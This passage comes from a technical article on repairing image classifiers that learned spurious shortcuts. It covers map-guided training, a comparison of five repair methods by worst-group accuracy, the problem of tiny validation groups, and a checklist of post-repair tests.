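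In one case in the study, the maps seem to have made a real improvement look larger than it was. The researchers trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on images in which the square matched the label 95 percent of the time, some without guidance and others with all four kinds together. The guided networks had higher accuracy without the shortcut, higher foreground-only accuracy and lower shortcut-only accuracy than the unguided ones, and their maps marked the object more. But their maps scored lower on faithfulness, which the researchers measured by replacing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues think the guidance moved the maps further towards the object than it moved the networks' behaviour.

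A high faithfulness score wouldn't confirm the repair either. If a network relies on the square, a map that marks the square is faithful, but the network is still faulty. When sufficiency improved the networks trained with strongly predictive backgrounds, faithfulness scores fell for all six attribution methods tested.

The maps also improved less with occlusion, LIME and SHAP than with gradient methods, because the guidance had used gradients. A masking method is therefore the better choice for inspecting maps after this kind of training, and it is a warning sign if a gradient map has improved much more than an occlusion map.

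### Other repairs and the smallest groups

Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts, using a ResNet-18 each time. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. These are the averages over their nine datasets, with correct information about which images had the shortcut for every method that needs it:

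| Repair | What it does | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the internal activations | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity along that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
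| CFKD | Adds edited images to the training set | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. It changes each image until the network's prediction flips, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the watermark has changed, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. In the experiments, the expert was a second network trained on balanced data, so CFKD used information that was not available to the other methods. It clearly failed on one dataset, tissue images from two hospitals, where accuracy for the worst group fell from 42 to 36 percent.

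RR-ClArC came second, although it also penalises gradients. It differs from the invariance penalty by targeting one identified shortcut inside the network instead of everything outside a mask. That may explain why it did better, but we can't be sure because the two studies used different data. RR-ClArC also depends on knowing which images have the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's groups instead of the correct ones on a dataset of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC lowered the average from 72.5 to 68.8 percent.

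Most of these datasets had only two validation images in each rare group, which is far too few to choose between repairs. Suppose one repaired network is right on 80 percent of a rare group and another on 60 percent. With two images, the worse network gets the higher score 15 percent of the time, and the two tie 39 percent of the time. Training images can't be used instead, because a network can be right about all of them and still fail on new images. On seven of the nine datasets, the unrepaired network was right about every training image in its worst group, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was between 1 and 42 percent.

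If the shortcut is easy to edit, the developer can create the missing images. Adding the tag to 500 ordinary test images from other classes creates a rare group large enough to measure its accuracy to within about four percentage points. Shortcuts that are hard to edit convincingly, such as a person's gender or a laboratory's staining process, require new images from another source.

### Checks after a repair

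A developer can check a repair with images that took no part in the retraining:

1. Repeat the edits that confirmed the bug, and compare the number of changed labels before and after the repair.
2. Run the foreground-only and shortcut-only tests, with fillings that the retraining didn't use.
3. Measure accuracy for each combination of class and shortcut, and look at the worst one.
4. Measure accuracy on images from another source, if any are available.
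5. Compute and group the maps again, in case the network has replaced the old shortcut with a new one.

With 5,000 test images, adding the shortcut, removing it, and running the two separate tests take at most 20,000 forward passes. At up to 0.024 seconds per pass, this takes at most eight minutes.
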